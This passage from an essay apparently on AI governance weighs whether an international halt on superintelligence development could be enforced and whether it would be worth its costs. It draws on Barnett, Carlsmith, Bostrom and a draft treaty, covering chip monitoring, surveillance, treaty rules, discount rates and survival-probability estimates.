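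Barnett agrees that stopping algorithmic progress would help, but thinks it would require a worldwide police force to suppress what people usually consider free speech. He recalls Bostrom's scenario in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that officials can monitor. Such a regime could do harm long after the halt ended. Barnett points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after reunification.

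### Replies to Barnett

One reader answered that governments would give up the pause before they accepted total surveillance, so campaigning for a pause hardly makes a police state more likely. Barnett replied that about 26 percent of the world's people already live in closed autocracies. If the reader is right, a pause is less dangerous but also less durable, because governments would abandon it once enforcement became too oppressive.

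The comparison with tax havens is also weaker than it looks. A tax haven takes revenue from other countries but does not threaten their survival, so they do not consider using military force against it. Governments that believed superintelligence could kill their citizens would go much further to stop a country from building it. Even on tax, governments have made some progress. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate rate of 15 percent, although the G7 agreed four years later to exempt American companies from much of it. Barnett's comparison would be a good one, however, if governments thought that AI would only make its owner rich.

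Governments could also enforce a halt with much less than a police state for as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of specialised chips. They would have to watch data centres, a few factories and some tens of thousands of experts. Barnett's argument is therefore more convincing about a century-long halt than about a ten-year one.

Carlsmith similarly thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly for a good deal longer, but he doubts that a halt could last for decades. His main reason is that algorithms could keep improving. If the leading developers paused and methods went on improving at the usual rate, a rogue project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret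 research much more frightening than monitoring chips.

He does not think this makes restraint pointless. The first few years of a pause would be the most valuable for safety research, and countries have made enormous efforts when they believed their survival was at stake, as when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War. A government serious about stopping dangerous research at home could probably deter most of it, as governments already do with chemical weapons. Enforcing a halt between rival countries is harder, because one country would have to check for research that another might be secretly paying for.

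Carlsmith also asks how a halt would end safely. Within one country, a regulator could examine a company's evidence that its next model was safe and keep the details from competitors. But an international regulator would employ people from rival countries, so each government would expect its secrets to leak to the others. The United States might then have to choose between sharing its best methods with China and never getting permission to continue. A treaty with no procedure for approving new systems could avoid this problem, but a halt meant to be temporary might then have no agreed way to end.

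### AI and the conditions for a lasting halt

AI meets some of the conditions for a lasting agreement between rivals. The chip industry is the best reason for optimism, because an agreement among the United States, China, Taiwan, the Netherlands and a few others could cover nearly all production of advanced AI chips, although China is building its own supply chain.

Finished models have spread much further than the ability to make chips. In December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best model available for download was about three months behind the best public closed one. A treaty could stop companies from releasing better models, but it could not recall copies that people already have. With each month of delay, a secret project could therefore start from a more capable model. This adds to the danger, raised in *The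 Closing Window*, that governments will wait too long to act.

The forbidden activity is also hard to define. The draft treaty describes superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, an ability nobody could safely test. Its limits on calculations are clear, but the line between general and specialised research is not. A better way to train drug-design models might also improve models that design other AI systems. A government that wanted to cheat could therefore make substantial progress on forbidden research while presenting it as permitted work.

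Treaty members would detect a large training run quickly, but a small research project slowly or not at all. A treaty needs roughly the opposite, because a small project could find a method that makes a large training run unnecessary, and the other members might first hear of it after the cheater had finished.

The draft treaty would compensate members by letting them keep using the AI they already have. Companies could still sell it to hospitals, offices and schools, so a halt would cost far less than a ban on all AI. But China would have to accept its position behind the United States, which would have to stop building on its lead. AI companies, which already earn many billions of dollars a year, would have the money and the motive to press for an early end to the halt.

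The rules for changing the treaty would help keep the halt formally in place, because the council could raise the limit on training only if both the United States and China agreed. But the same rule could gradually make the halt ineffective. If some algorithmic progress continued, the council would have to lower the limit regularly to prevent the same abilities, and either country could block the change. The head of the technical body could lower the limit in an emergency, but only for thirty days without the council's approval.

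Halting AI development for several years therefore looks feasible if the leading governments want to do it, but a permanent halt looks much less feasible. AI's dependence on rare and visible hardware helps most to make a halt feasible, and technical progress is more likely to weaken that condition than any other.

### What never building it would cost

Even if a permanent halt were possible, people might not want one. It would mean giving up the wealth and medical cures that Barnett expects from advanced AI. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo useful abilities, but they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction too great a risk to take for them. Aguirre hopes that tool AI could supply most of the benefits without the danger. Carlsmith expects more of the benefits to be lost, though he agrees that narrower systems could do a great deal.

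The value lost to a delay depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, putting off the benefits for a century removes 95 percent of their present value, so the delay is almost as bad as never having them. At a rate of zero, the same delay loses very little of the total value if humanity lasts for millions of years, but a permanent halt still loses all of it. People who give future generations full weight therefore have the strongest reason both to accept a long delay and to oppose a permanent halt.

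Bostrom has argued both for and against long delays. Two decades ago, he concluded that a utilitarian might accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk to humanity's survival by one percentage point. Barnett objects that this argument treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a civilisation millions of years from now would be as valuable as one that people could build soon. In 2026, Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today and concluded that they should accept a delay of a few years at most, because about 0.75 percent of them die each year and safe superintelligence might have saved many of those who die.

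Carlsmith uses the same reasoning to work out when waiting is worthwhile. Another year's delay improves the chance of survival if

fall in AI risk over the year > other yearly risk × (1 − present AI risk)

This is a close approximation when the yearly risks are small, and it assumes that safe superintelligence would end the non-AI risk. If superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a person with a 0.75 percent yearly risk of death gains from waiting if the AI risk falls by at least 0.6 percentage points a year. For civilisation as a whole, Carlsmith assumes a 0.1 percent yearly risk from other disasters such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so the AI risk would have to fall by only 0.08 percentage points a year to justify waiting. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk that quickly for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

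The same assumptions count against waiting forever. If developers built superintelligence now at a 20 percent risk, civilisation would have an 80 percent chance of surviving. Suppose ten years of research would halve the risk, a hundred years would cut it to 5 percent, and a thousand years would remove it. The chance of survival would be 89 percent after a ten-year wait and 86 percent after a hundred years, but only 37 percent after a thousand, because some other disaster would probably have destroyed civilisation first. A civilisation that never built superintelligence would almost certainly perish eventually.

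That conclusion depends on the other risks staying the same. If people reduced the 0.1 percent risk by a hundredth of its level each year, civilisation would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence. Never building superintelligence would then be safer than building it if doing so carried a risk above 10 percent. Superintelligence might also create new dangers, such as new weapons, instead of ending the old ones. The case for never building it is therefore strongest if its risks will stay high and people can make the world safer by other means.

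The debate is about power as well as survival. Carlsmith worries that an international halt could concentrate power, especially if one country used military force to enforce it or if all development moved into a single project. Democracies might also lose their lead to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Both dangers are real, and a treaty with an executive council of two countries might not reassure everyone else.

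Opponents of a pause argued in November 2026 that it would end the investment boom and be hard to reverse. They are probably right about the boom. Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect better models, and companies that could not train better models would need fewer chips. These companies could still sell access to their existing models, but prices would fall as rivals caught up.

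Whether the damage would last is less clear. After a five-year pause, most of today's chips would be near the end of their useful lives, and many engineers would have found other work. But investors have returned to AI after earlier collapses, and this time they would know that the technology had earned a lot of money. For supporters of a short pause, a slow restart would be a drawback, which they could reduce by announcing in advance what would end the pause. Supporters of a lasting halt might welcome a slow restart because it would make the halt harder to undo.
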